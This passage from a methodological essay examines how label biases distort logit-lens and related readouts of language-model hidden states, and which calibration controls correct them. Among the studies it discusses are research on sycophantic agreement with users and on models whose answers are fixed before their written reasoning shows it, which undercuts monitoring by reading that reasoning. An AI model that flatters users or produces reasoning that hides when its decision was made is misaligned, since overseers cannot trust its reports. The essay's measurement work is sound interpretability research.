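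Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) provide part of this for multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They plot the average logit lens score of each option letter next to the highest score of any other token, so readers can see where the letters overtake all other tokens. They also tried prompts with the option labels Q, Z, R and X. In Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the letters A to D sometimes scored highest at first even though they were not options, and the labels from the prompt overtook them only in a late layer. A readout restricted to Q, Z, R and X would have named one of those four at every layer. But the plots cover only questions that the model answered correctly, so G is 1 at the final layer because of how the questions were selected.

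Gupta and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They define a model's transition from gathering options to choosing among them as the first layer where the top-ranked tokens are exactly the available options. When Llama3-8B classified sentiment, "neutral" was among the top tokens in the middle layers, although the only options were "positive" and "negative". The measured transition therefore came later than their experiment with swapped hidden states indicated.

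The fake-news study randomised its options, so letters and verdicts need separate counts. A readout that always gives A would show up only in the letter counts, and one that always gives "fake" only in the verdict counts.

The verdict counts matter for the main result of Singh and colleagues. They tested articles that a language model had rewritten, with fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real news in the style of tabloids. Under the worst of these attacks, LLaMA-3-8B's final accuracy on one dataset fell from 0.869 to 0.371. Always giving the same verdict would score 0.5 on a balanced set, so a constant answer can't explain the fall. But the model could still strongly favour one verdict. If it always answers with one of the two letters, an accuracy of 0.371 allows a D for verdicts of up to 0.87. At that limit, the model would label every fake article and about 74% of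 the real ones as real. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a table of verdicts by class to tell a reversal from a one-sided error, and they leave this to future work.

### Options first, choice later

Gupta and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and a question, then tracked the average rank of each answer option across the layers. In Pythia-6.9B, once the letters A to D had reached the top ranks of the vocabulary, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. In the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Other models had similar biases, and GPT2-XL's were extreme.

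A label preference affects the claim that the later layers reason about which option to choose. If "positive" is the top label on nearly every review until the last layer, the argmax labels give almost no evidence that the model makes a choice before then. The claim that models gather the options first is not affected, because it compares the options with the rest of the vocabulary.

How often "positive" comes first is harder to establish. With two labels in the top two places, an average rank determines D. An average of 1.2 for "positive" means that it comes first on 80% of reviews and second on the rest, so D is 0.8 and H is 0.72 bits. With four labels, an average rank doesn't determine D. A could have an average rank of 1.9 because it comes first on 70% of questions and last on 30%, or because it comes first on 10% and second on 90%. In the second case, a different letter could come first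 on 90% of questions. Average ranks by letter don't give G either, since they don't involve the correct answers.

The same study does count winners in another task, in which the models continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus took more than 75% of the top places, compared with 33% at the last layer. D at the first layer must therefore be at least 0.075, but it could be ten times that. (Gupta and colleagues ran separate checks on whether the tuned lens causes this preference.)

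Almost 80% of those early predictions differ from the final one, so roughly a fifth match it. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the early predictions are guesses. But some guesses would match by chance, and the published shares aren't enough to work out how many. If the first layer always predicted the same common token, the match rate would equal that token's share of the final predictions. That share would be 3.3% if the ten tokens were equally common among the final predictions, but it could approach 33% if one token made up nearly all of the ten tokens' combined share.

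### An accuracy jump from 25%

*The Hard Decision Layer* reports accuracy for 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with 100 questions in each. It identifies the layer at which the model's eventual answer rises most in average rank. For Qwen3-4B, this is layer 25 of 36 on every benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy is 0.26 before that layer and 0.87 from there on.

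The higher figure, a G of 0.87, rules out a dominant label. If each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions, the readout can give any one letter on at most 25% + 13% = 38% of them. At layer 25, the eventual answer has an average rank of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is what 99 first places and one second place would produce. So each label's count at layer 25 is within one question of its final count.

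Harder questions allow a larger bias towards one label because the model answers fewer of them correctly. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, Mistral-7B's accuracy is only 0.33 from its decision layer onwards. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, D could be as high as 0.92.

Before the decision layer, accuracy is mostly close to 25%. The paper treats this as random chance and concludes that the model essentially selects its answer at the decision layer. But a readout that always gives A would also score 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options. In tests with three and five options, Qwen's accuracy before the layer was 0.32 and 0.22, close to the 1/3 and 1/5 expected from either random guessing or a constant label.

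The paper's other observations don't exclude a constant label either. A label offset that favours A at one layer and C at the next would change the order of the options on every question at once, causing the frequent changes that the paper describes before the decision layer. The paper also finds that the decision layer rarely moves between benchmarks or after fine-tuning, and takes this as a sign of how the model organises its computation. But the prompts share a template, so their label offsets are probably similar and could shrink at the same layer on each benchmark.

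Some of the results indicate that the earlier layers contain information about the answer. Mistral-7B has an accuracy of 0.45 on CommonsenseQA before its decision layer. Always choosing the same letter would match that only if the letter were correct on 45 of the 100 questions, which is very unlikely if each letter is correct equally often in the long run. The choice of labels also affects accuracy. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 0.28 before its decision layer when the options are A to D, but 0.43 when they are 1 to 4. Perhaps the model processes numbered options earlier, or perhaps the letters have a large offset that hides the same information. The second explanation would be more plausible if the readout chose A almost every time at those layers.

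In one caption, "before" means an average over the earlier layers, but in another it means the single layer just before the decision layer. If the figures are averages, they could combine layers that favour different letters.

### Is 32% better than always naming the commonest answer?

In Llama-3.1-8B, Rana's readout identifies the model's answer on 32% of test questions at layer 14, just before the rate jumps to 71%. Rana calculates chance as one divided by the number of candidates, which gives 4% for countries and 10% for sports. These figures are too low if some answers are much more common than others.

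A nearest-average readout can favour one label. If h is a question's state and c is the average state for an answer, both measured from the centre of all the states, then

distance² = |h|² − 2 c · h + |c|²

The first term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is nearest. The last term doesn't change between questions, so it acts as a label offset that favours answers whose average lies near the centre. Rana does not report whether one answer dominated in practice.

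He also doesn't publish how often each answer occurred, so the baseline is missing. The most common answer of each kind would have to make up about 32% of the model's answers, on average, to account for the 32% figure. For countries, that is nearly eight times an even share. That seems unlikely in a question set built around 62 recurring answers, although a model's wrong answers could cluster on a few large countries. Across the four models, the figures before the jump range from 20% to 55%, and at 55% the most common answers would have to cover more than half the questions.

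Rana's control with shuffled answers scored 6–8%, but this may not rule out a readout that only favours one label. His description suggests that he rebuilt the averages from the shuffled answers. The rebuilt readout could then spread its guesses evenly and score about one divided by the number of candidates, however common the top answer was. The control would rule out such a readout if the labels had stayed fixed during the shuffle, because a readout that always gives the same answer scores the same before and after.

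A plot of the states gives better evidence. At layer 14, a few countries, such as India, already stand apart from the rest. Rana suggests that the early signal may come from information the model associates with the subject's name before it retrieves the fact. A readout that could distinguish only a few countries this way would give more than one label and would often be right when it named one of them. So the 32% probably exceeds the score of a constant answer, but the evidence is indirect. Rana has released the data, so this can be checked by counting the model's answers.

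The jump itself has firmer support from a measure that doesn't involve picking a winning answer. Rana measured how far apart the answers' averages are relative to how widely questions scatter around their own answer's average. This ratio rises 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. The two steps into and out of the jump layer account for 16–32% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5–13% if the rise were even across layers.

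For sports, the jump is only 7–19 percentage points, compared with 41–52 for the other kinds of answer. Rana can't say whether this is because sports aren't names or because there are at most ten of them. The smaller jump could also come from uneven answers, since a readout that always named one very common sport would already have a high score before the jump.

### Readout artifact or real preference

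Label counts can establish that one label dominates at a layer, but not whether the lens or the model is responsible.

Some models strongly prefer one label. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used two-option philosophy questions to test whether models agree with an opinion the user has just stated. It reports that Gemma 2 27B has a 93% bias towards option A. This figure describes the model's actual output, not a lens readout. If it means that the model picks A on 93% of questions, H is 0.37 bits out of a possible 1.

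Kelkar and colleagues showed each of their 300 questions with the options in both orders, so the answer that agreed with the user was A on exactly half of the 600 prompts. They also report that Gemma gave the agreeing answer 59.7% of the time before they intervened. That rate and the 93% can't both describe the same prompts. If the model picks A on 93% of them, it can give the agreeing answer on at most 50% + 7% = 57%. A rate of 59.7% limits D to about 0.90. Perhaps the 93% comes from only one order of the options, or measures something else. If D is near that limit, a logit lens that gave A on nine questions in ten at Gemma's last layer would be accurate.

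Much older models have a similar bias. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that GPT-2 models favour A when the prompt contains no worked examples. *Anchored Answers* (2024) traces this preference to particular attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The main ones are in layers 8 and 10 of the 12 in GPT-2 Small, and layers 31 and 34 of the 48 in GPT2-XL. In one example where B was correct, more attention went from the prompt's final colon to the token "A" than to "B". The bias reaches the output, so it comes from the model itself.

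It may also explain why Gupta and colleagues found the most extreme option biases in GPT2-XL, since the tuned lens would reproduce a bias in the model's output. However, their prompts did include worked examples.

A preference may also appear only near the end of the network. *Benford's Curse* (2025) applies the logit lens to cases where a model was very uncertain about which digit to write. The digit 1 had little advantage in the intermediate layers but a strong one in the last few, and the paper concludes that digit bias arises mainly there. The preference at the last layer must be the model's own, but where it starts is less certain, because the logit lens could miss a preference that the middle layers encode in different coordinates. The paper shows only a heatmap of the preferences in selected uncertain cases, which isn't enough to calculate H or D for a full test set.

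### Confidence ratings that are nearly always 5

Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, report both a dominant share and an entropy, but for confidence ratings rather than a layer-wise readout. They gave language models a question and up to five retrieved passages, adding one passage per round. In each round, the model answered and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The rating was 5 in 96.5% of rounds, so D is 0.965. The entropy was 0.182 nats (0.26 bits), compared with a maximum of 1.61 nats for five equally common ratings. With this D, the entropy had to be between 0.15 and 0.20 nats, so it adds only that the remaining 3.5% included more than one other rating.

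The ratings have an entropy of 0.26 bits, which limits how useful they can be. An answer rated 5 was correct about 57% of the time, so identifying the correct answers would take nearly 1 bit per answer, and the ratings can supply at most about a quarter of that. In Qwen 3.6-27B, every rating was 5 by the fourth round of the calibration data, and the ratings carried no information from then on.

The model's token probabilities were more informative than the ratings. For the first token of each answer, Kieback and colleagues measured the gap in log-probability between the two most likely candidates. In Qwen, this gap averaged 6.71 nats for correct answers and 3.96 for incorrect ones. Their description of this separation as 40 times better than that of the ratings has no clear meaning, because it compares a difference of 2.75 nats with a difference of 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Brier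 scores, which measure the mean squared error of a predicted probability, are easier to compare. The score was 0.199 for the gap and 0.235 for the ratings, against 0.246 for an uninformative baseline.

Kieback and colleagues suggest that the ratings collapse because of instruction tuning and training on human feedback, since all three of their main models behave this way. But the wording of the prompt also matters, because when they asked for the rating before the answer, the share of 5s fell to 62.7% and the entropy rose to 0.839 nats. The ratings became useful enough that a rule based on them was the best way to decide when to stop retrieving passages. However, the answers got worse, and their score after five rounds fell from 69.4 to 63.8 out of 100.

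## Controlled comparisons that remove or reverse a label preference

If a readout gives A on 94 of 100 problems, its scores may still separate the problems well by correct answer, or they may reflect only a preference for A. Researchers can test which is true by changing one thing, such as the threshold, the meaning of the labels or the input, while keeping everything else the same.

### Comparing each label with its own usual probability

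In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) corrected for label preference in a layer-by-layer study. They gave language models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, either with correct labels or with each label consistently replaced by a wrong one, and decoded every layer with the logit lens. On a task that asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, the model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" whichever was correct, so they did not simply check which label had the higher probability.

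With two labels, a problem counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median probability over the dataset. With k labels, the threshold is the (k − 1)/k quantile, which the label's probability exceeds on one problem in k. Only the threshold changes, while the problems, hidden states and lens stay the same.

In the earlier two-label example, A led by 4 on the A problems and by 2 on the B problems, so its probability was 98% on the A problems and 88% on the B problems. On a balanced set, A's median lies between these values, so A is above its median on every A problem. B's probability is 12% on the B problems and 2% on the A problems, so B is above its median on every B problem. Raw accuracy is 50% and calibrated accuracy is 100%. If the scores were unrelated to the problems, each label would be above its median on half of them regardless of the answer, and calibrated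 accuracy would stay near 50%.

The same comparison can show that a jump in accuracy is misleading. In the earlier example, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% before calibration, but calibrated accuracy is 100% at both layers. If a jump remains after calibration, a shrinking gap between the label offsets can't be the only cause.

Halawi and colleagues found that, with calibration, correct and wrong examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers before the two accuracies diverged. In GPT-J, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, the wrong examples increasingly reduced accuracy. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy with wrong examples was 47.7% when the researchers removed the effect of all layers after the 16th, but 37.4% when they ran the whole model.

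Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers were much noisier, and on some datasets their accuracy fell to the chance baseline. From the raw figures for those datasets alone, a reader would have concluded that the early layers contained no information about the answer. The advantage of stopping early depends less on calibration, since it still appeared on most datasets when calibration was removed.

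The quantile rule requires a batch of problems and roughly balanced labels. With two labels, it assigns each label to half the problems, even if the true split is uneven. If A is correct on 90 of 100 problems, even a readout that ranks them perfectly gets only 60 right, because 40 A problems fall below the median and are labelled B. Always answering A would get 90 right. If the true shares are known, moving the threshold to match them solves this.

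Small batches also cause errors under the median rule. If each problem's correct label is drawn at random with equal probability, a batch of 20 is rarely split exactly 10 to 10, and a perfect readout would average about 91% accuracy. With 1,000 problems, it would average about 99%.

Since the rule forces an even split between two labels, argmax entropy and the dominant-label fraction have to come from the uncorrected scores. With more than two labels, several can pass their thresholds on the same problem, or none can, so calibrated accuracy doesn't correspond to any actual set of answers. The offset can also still affect how problems rank by a label's probability. If A dominates, C's probability depends almost entirely on the difference between C's score and A's, so the ranking mostly ignores how C compares with B. Subtracting each label's average score before comparing labels avoids this.

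### A prompt with no content

Another way to estimate the offset needs only one extra prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021) keep the instructions and worked examples but replace the test input with a placeholder such as "N/A". They record each label's probability on this prompt, divide the label's probability on real inputs by it, and rescale. This is equivalent to subtracting the label preference measured on the placeholder from the label scores on every problem.

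With no worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classified news articles into four topics with 43.9% accuracy before the correction and 73.9% after it. With four worked examples, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across different choices of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. The correction is the same for every article, so the extra correct answers must have come from information already in the scores. These results are for the model's final outputs, but running the placeholder prompt once would give the corresponding scores at every layer.

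The method works only if the placeholder induces the same preference as a real problem. In the two-label example, a placeholder on which A leads by 3 gives the right correction. If A leads by only 1, the correction is too small and A still wins on every problem. If A leads by 5, the correction is too large and the constant answer switches from A to B.

*Batch Calibration* (2023) reports a case where the placeholder introduces a bias. The task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the prompt contains "N/A" in place of both the question and the sentence. The model leans towards "entailment", apparently because the two texts match. Using random words instead of "N/A" did not remove the bias on this task either.

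Liu and colleagues found that the preference for common tokens is strongest when the context provides little information, and "N/A" provides almost none. If the label words differ in frequency, using this placeholder could therefore also lead to an overestimate of how much the readout favours the more common word on real problems.

### Swapping what the labels mean

Another control is to swap the meanings of the labels, which requires neither a batch nor a placeholder. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a language model to judge partly written solutions to arithmetic problems by answering A or B. In the later version of their test, they asked about each solution twice and changed only the meaning of the letters, so that A meant "correct" once and "incorrect" once, in either order.

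Let z₊ be the log-odds of "correct" under the first assignment and z₋ the log-odds of "correct" under the second. Then:

- symmetrised score = (z₊ + z₋) / 2
- bias term = (z₊ − z₋) / 2

Suppose s is the evidence that the solution is correct and β is the lean towards A. In the first assignment, A means "correct", so the lean raises the score for that verdict and z₊ = s + β. In the second, A means "incorrect", so the lean lowers the score and z₋ = s − β. The average of the two readings is s, and half their difference is β. With a lean of 3 and evidence of +1, the readings are 4 and −2, which give a symmetrised score of 1 and a bias of 3. With the same lean and evidence of −1, the readings are 2 and −4, and the score is −1.

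Across 136 pairs from their first round of tests, Zhu and Zhang found a median bias of 0.25. The middle half of the values ranged from −0.19 to 0.88, and the absolute value exceeded 1.39 in 5% of pairs. In 1,496 new pairs, the median was 0.31. They judge the bias to be about as large as the signal. The bias would not have shown up in label counts, because the model answered A 734 times and B 760 times in the first round, for a dominant-label fraction of 0.51 and an argmax entropy of almost exactly 1 bit.

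The bias also varied with the solution. Its median was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones, so subtracting one constant from every score would not have removed it. The symmetrised score can handle this variation because it cancels the bias separately for each solution.

Averaging the two readings removes the bias, but if the bias depends on whether the solution is correct, averaging also discards information about correctness. The model may sometimes have associated a letter with good solutions regardless of what the prompt said the letter meant. That would explain why reversing the meanings tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, with a median rank correlation of −0.63.

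The label preference must also be the same under both assignments to cancel. If it is β₁ under the first and β₂ under the second, (β₁ − β₂)/2 remains in the symmetrised score. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that such interactions between the labels and the prompt can remain.

The study examined final outputs from a commercial service, but the formulas also apply to the scores at each layer. Counting how often the winning letter changes after the swap would also be useful, and it requires no answer key. The letter never changes if a readout always gives A, and it changes on every problem if the readout follows the verdict perfectly. If the readout chose randomly and independently between A and B each time, the letter would change half the time.

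A layer with a symmetrised score near zero may still contain information about the problem. For example, it might represent a news article as fake without yet linking "fake" to the correct letter. Halawi and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this with film reviews. After misleading worked examples, early layers classified the reviews better than chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were A and B. So a readout using meaningful words may detect information that a readout using arbitrary letters misses.

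### Rotating the options

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can reorder the options instead. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether remarks such as "I think the answer is B" change a model's answer. They rotated the options by a fixed rule so that the correct answer fell on each letter equally often.

Rotation prevents a letter preference from inflating accuracy, but the preference still affects the scores. Each question appears in only one order, so the bias term can't be calculated. Running each question in all four rotations would put each option under each letter once, so averaging an option's four scores would give every option the same contribution from letter preferences. This would take four passes per question.

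Yao and colleagues remove most of the remaining bias by comparing the same question with and without the remark. They measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and how much the remark reduces that lead. A constant lean towards B is the same with and without the remark, so it cancels out. Merely mentioning B might still raise its score, so they also test a sentence that mentions a letter without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B") and use its effect as a floor.

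When the models were also allowed to continue writing, the letter they wrote matched the highest-scoring one at least 98.5% of the time, except for two base models, which sometimes wrote no letter. This check is possible only at the last layer, because models don't write answers from intermediate layers.

### Inputs on which the favoured label should lose

Photographs of dogs can't reveal a readout that says "dog" about everything. Lee and colleagues therefore added photographs of cats, keeping the model and the two candidate words the same. They used existing outlines of the animals to pick out the relevant image patches, then calculated a discrimination margin:

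margin = share of dog patches where "dog" beats "cat" − share of cat patches where "dog" beats "cat"

A readout that always favours "dog" has a margin of 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect one has a margin of 1. With equal numbers of dog and cat patches, the margin equals the corrected score defined earlier.

The logit lens favoured "dog" until about layer 45 of 78. Under this lens, the margin was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and fell to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41–43. Looking only at the dog photographs would have made the early layers seem better than they were.

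A margin of zero means that the winning words don't distinguish the animals, but the scores still might, as in the two-label example. The Jacobian lens results indicate that the hidden states contained the information needed to tell the animals apart. Applying the median rule to the logit lens scores would show whether they also distinguish the animals once any offset is removed.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give an example from final outputs. They asked models for a one-word verdict on each of 2,000 online posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The base version of OLMo 3 sided with the poster in 99.7% of cases and that of SmolLM3 in 0.2%. From these rates, OLMo 3 seems extremely sycophantic and SmolLM3 extremely strict.

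Yang and colleagues then used 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. OLMo 3 absolved both narrators in 98.6% of pairs, and SmolLM3 in 0.1%. The researchers conclude that the base models give nearly the same label regardless of the post. They restrict this warning to base models, but the final version of Tülu 3 was just as constant, absolving the author in 99.4% of the single posts and both narrators in 99.7% of the pairs.

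Tülu 3's answer might be constant because the model favours one label or because it always sides with whoever is telling the story. The pairs do not distinguish these explanations, but swapping what the labels mean would help to do so.

### A push towards A that was partly a push towards "Agree"

Yang and colleagues also encountered a label preference when they tried to change a model's behaviour. They calculated a direction in the hidden states that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, and balanced the answer letters so that the direction would not simply encode A or B. They then added or subtracted this direction one layer at a time and measured the probability of the agreeing option on 300 new questions. For each model, they selected the layer where the total effect of adding and subtracting was largest.

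At that layer in SmolLM3-3B, subtracting the direction lowered the average probability of the agreeing option from 83% to 57%, as expected. But adding it also lowered the probability, to 65%. In free-form answers, however, adding the direction raised another model's rating of SmolLM3's sycophancy from 23 to 49.5 out of 100.

The direction's effect on the choice of letter explains much of this contradiction. Adding the direction raised the log-odds of A over B by 3.5, and subtracting it lowered them by 3.4. The agreeing option was A on half the questions, so a strong push towards either letter increases agreement on one half and reduces it on the other. The reductions are larger because the model already favours the agreeing option. If the model started with an 83% chance of choosing that option on every question, a push of 3.5 towards A would raise the chance to 99% on half of them and lower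 it to 13% on the other half, for an average of 56%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a letter effect dominates the A/B measure at the layers with the largest differences.

They also repeated the test with the order of the options reversed. On 200 of the 300 questions, A had originally meant "Agree" and B "Disagree". In SmolLM3, reversing the order changed the sign of the push, which suggests that much of it followed the word "Agree" rather than the letter. Zhu and Zhang's formulas can separate the part of the push that stays with the letter (half the sum of the two pushes) from the part that follows the option's text (half their difference). The last two columns are calculated this way from the published averages for adding the direction at full strength, assuming that the two parts add up.

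| Model | Push towards A, original order | Push towards A, reversed order | Part that stays with the letter | Part that follows the option text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | +3.53 | −1.41 | +1.1 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.09 | +0.12 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.22 | −1.49 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

In Tülu 3, the calculation suggests a push towards the letter B and a push towards the text under A. In the original order, these nearly cancel and the net push is close to zero, so a test with only that order would have missed both.

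However, the letter effect can't fully explain the SmolLM3 result. A fixed push towards A raises the log-odds of the agreeing option on half the questions and lowers them equally on the other half, so it should cancel in the average. But adding the direction still lowered the average by 1.9. Perhaps steering this strong also disrupts the model's processing of the question. Applying the direction only to the model's own turn almost eliminated the push towards A, and the average log-odds of the agreeing option moved slightly in the expected directions (+0.25 for adding and −0.51 for subtracting).

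### Whether a correction can create a signal or erase a preference

Subtracting the same number from a label's score on every problem can't make scores that are unrelated to the correct answers informative. But choosing the number that gives the highest accuracy on those same problems can make them look informative. If researchers had random scores for 100 balanced two-label problems and tried every possible number, the best one would get about 56% right on average. The figure would be higher if they also chose the best of 32 layers.

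The quantile rule avoids most of this danger because it uses the shares of the correct labels but not the answers to individual problems. It is still better to estimate the thresholds on one set of problems and apply them unchanged to another. This tests whether the preference is stable. It also makes the label counts informative again, because nothing forces the second set to split evenly.

A correction can also make a negligible difference look important. If A leads by 3.001 on the A problems and 2.999 on the B problems, calibrated accuracy is 100%. Rankings based on tiny differences can be unstable. When Zhu and Zhang repeated their symmetrised measurements, the probabilities typically changed by less than 0.01, but the rankings of four solutions to the same task had a median correlation of only 0.40. The two closest solutions typically differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the noise.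 A model running on a researcher's own machine may be more stable, but a report of calibrated accuracy still needs to include the size of the separation and how much it varies between runs.

The opposite risk is that the correction removes a preference the model really has. The median rule would label half the narrators in Tülu 3's moral verdicts as at fault, although the model's own verdicts clear nearly all of them. The corrected verdicts might show which posts the model rates as more blameworthy, but they would misrepresent the verdicts it gives. The same applies at the last layer of a layer-wise study, where the uncorrected scores are the model's actual output. Calibrated accuracy there measures how well the scores separate the problems, and only uncorrected accuracy measures how often the model answers correctly, so a study needs to report both.

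## Whether a second readout agrees, and what agreement is worth

Researchers can also test a readout by decoding the same hidden states with a different method. Agreement between the two is good evidence only if the methods are unlikely to share a label preference, or if they agree more often than their label counts would predict. For example, two readouts that each give A on 94 of 100 problems must agree on at least 88 of them, because each gives another answer on only six.

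### Three alternatives to the logit lens

The tuned lens has a trained matrix T and a trained constant vector b for each layer:

scores at that layer = W · LN(T h + b)

Belrose and colleagues start with values of T and b that leave the hidden state unchanged, so training begins from the logit lens. They then adjust T and b over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, keeping the language model fixed. They minimise the KL divergence between the final layer's probabilities and the lens's, which is zero when the two are identical. Training doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't reward a lens for extracting an answer that the model itself wouldn't give.

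The tuned lens's constant b can correct for the later layers' average update, which the logit lens leaves out. However, b is fitted to ordinary text, which rarely resembles the end of an exam question. If the later layers add a different average update after "Answer:", the readout could still favour one letter. The tuned lens also uses the model's own output matrix and learns to reproduce any preference for the letter A in the final output.

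Training the lens can also make it favour one label. Suppose the hidden state at some layer contains no information about the next token. The lens then minimises the divergence by outputting the same probabilities for every input, equal to the final layer's average. The most common token would always rank first, so the dominant-label fraction would be 1 even if the training had worked perfectly.

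The Jacobian lens replaces this training with a measurement of the model's own gradients. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For each layer, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calculates how a small change in the hidden state would alter the final state at the same position and at later ones, then averages the matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts. With J for the average, the readout is

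probabilities at that layer = softmax(W · LN(J h))

The matrix J is meant to correct for changes of coordinates between layers, which the logit lens ignores. But a linear approximation of the later layers is J h plus a constant, and the formula leaves out the constant. This could leave a label offset, much as ignoring later updates can in the logit lens. Both lenses also use the same output matrix and any constants in the final normalisation. Averaging over later positions might add a preference for words that the model tends to write at some point in ordinary text.

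The paper describes the readouts in about the first third of the layers as noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Even in the first layers, though, Lee and colleagues could tell dogs from cats with a Jacobian lens, perhaps because comparing two words is easier than ranking a whole vocabulary.

An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 found no improvement over the logit lens. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it ranked that token higher at only one of 23 layers. The replication estimated J from just 30 text sequences, though using 150 made little difference. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2, so the result may not apply to larger models.

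One variant in the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J and gave better ranks than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Argmax entropy was therefore at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, compared with 5.9 bits if every prompt had a different top token. Counting the top tokens was enough to show that the better ranks came from favouring common tokens.

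*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) decodes a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt. The method runs a model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at one position and layer. It then runs the model on a target prompt, replaces the state at a chosen position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue. One target prompt lists random tokens, each repeated after an arrow, and ends with a placeholder for the saved state. This pattern makes the model more likely to output whatever token the state represents. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the model's final prediction more often than the logit lens or a trained affine lens from about layer 10 onward.

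Patchscopes is more independent of the logit lens because it passes the inserted state through real layers before the output matrix. It still uses that matrix and the final normalisation, so both methods can favour common tokens. The target prompt is the same for every problem and could also bias the readout. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found their results robust to different example tokens, but a choice among four letters might be more sensitive to them. Inserting the average state of all the problems would show which letter the method favours without information about any particular problem.

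The remaining layers can also add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If a state represents France in a prompt about capitals, the later layers might supply "Paris". Patchscopes would then detect an answer that the model could reach from this state but had not yet computed.

Correlating the scores of two readouts avoids one problem with counting matching labels, because adding a constant to every score can change the labels but not the correlation. But a correlation can still overstate how closely the readouts agree on individual problems. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared the log-odds that Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o gave to true-or-false questions. The squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when true and false questions were analysed separately. Much of the overall agreement came from both models separating true from false. For a layer-wise readout,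 that separation would be useful evidence, so both the overall and within-group correlations are worth reporting.

### Does the tuned lens favour common words?

Gupta and colleagues claim that early layers guess common tokens, so they needed to rule out the possibility that the lens itself favours those tokens. They saw this pattern only with the tuned lens. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in those layers came from outside the thousand most common. They attribute this difference to the logit lens being unable to decode early states, and they ran two checks on the tuned lens.

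In the first test, the researchers averaged each token's probability over many text prefixes and compared the averages at four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B with those at the final layer. The tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. They concluded that the tuned lens does not assign extra probability to common tokens.

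This check can't rule out a constant answer. A lens that always output the final layer's average probabilities would match those averages exactly, even though it would rank the same token first for every prefix.

For the second check, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which "the" contributed only a thousandth as much to the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is better evidence, because it shows that "the" can rank first without direct training on it. But the other common tokens kept their full weight. All tokens share one matrix and one vector per layer, so an adjustment that raises "of" and "and" could raise "the" as well. Liu and colleagues' finding that a single direction approximately reproduces token frequencies makes this plausible. Reducing the weight of all common tokens together would be a stronger test.

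Gupta and colleagues also argue that if lens training created the preference for common tokens, it should appear at every layer, since all the lenses have the same loss. Common tokens dominate only in the early layers. But training favours common tokens only where the state has little information about the next token. The results support the claim that early states contain little of this information in a form the lens can use. They give less support to the claim that the model itself is guessing common tokens.

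### A readout with a threshold of 0.3

Li and colleagues made the most extensive attempt to validate a readout with other readouts. Across nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks, they count a model as committed to the answer after a reasoning step if the logit lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They also check whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their alignment score is the share of steps on which these two yes-or-no results match.

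The average score was 0.619. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's answer is often fixed before the text reveals it, and that the model then continues writing reasoning that no longer affects the answer. If this is right, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't tell when its answer was fixed.

This readout doesn't choose among labels, so a constant readout here would be one whose probability always stays on the same side of 0.3. Let s be the share of steps at which the text already contains the correct answer. A readout that is always below the threshold matches the text only before the answer appears, so its alignment score is 1 − s. One that is always above it matches only afterwards, so its score is s. Either score could be high, even though neither readout contains any information about the model's progress. The corrected score is zero for both.

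Li and colleagues report five checks on the logit lens. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to each one.

| Check | Published result | Could a readout that never exceeds 0.3 pass? | Could one that always exceeds 0.3 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lens matches the model's output at the last layer | Over 99% | Yes, at earlier layers | Yes, at earlier layers |
| Alignment is higher when the model's answer is correct | p = 0.001 for a DeepSeek-R1 model, 0.037 for Llama | Probably not | Yes |
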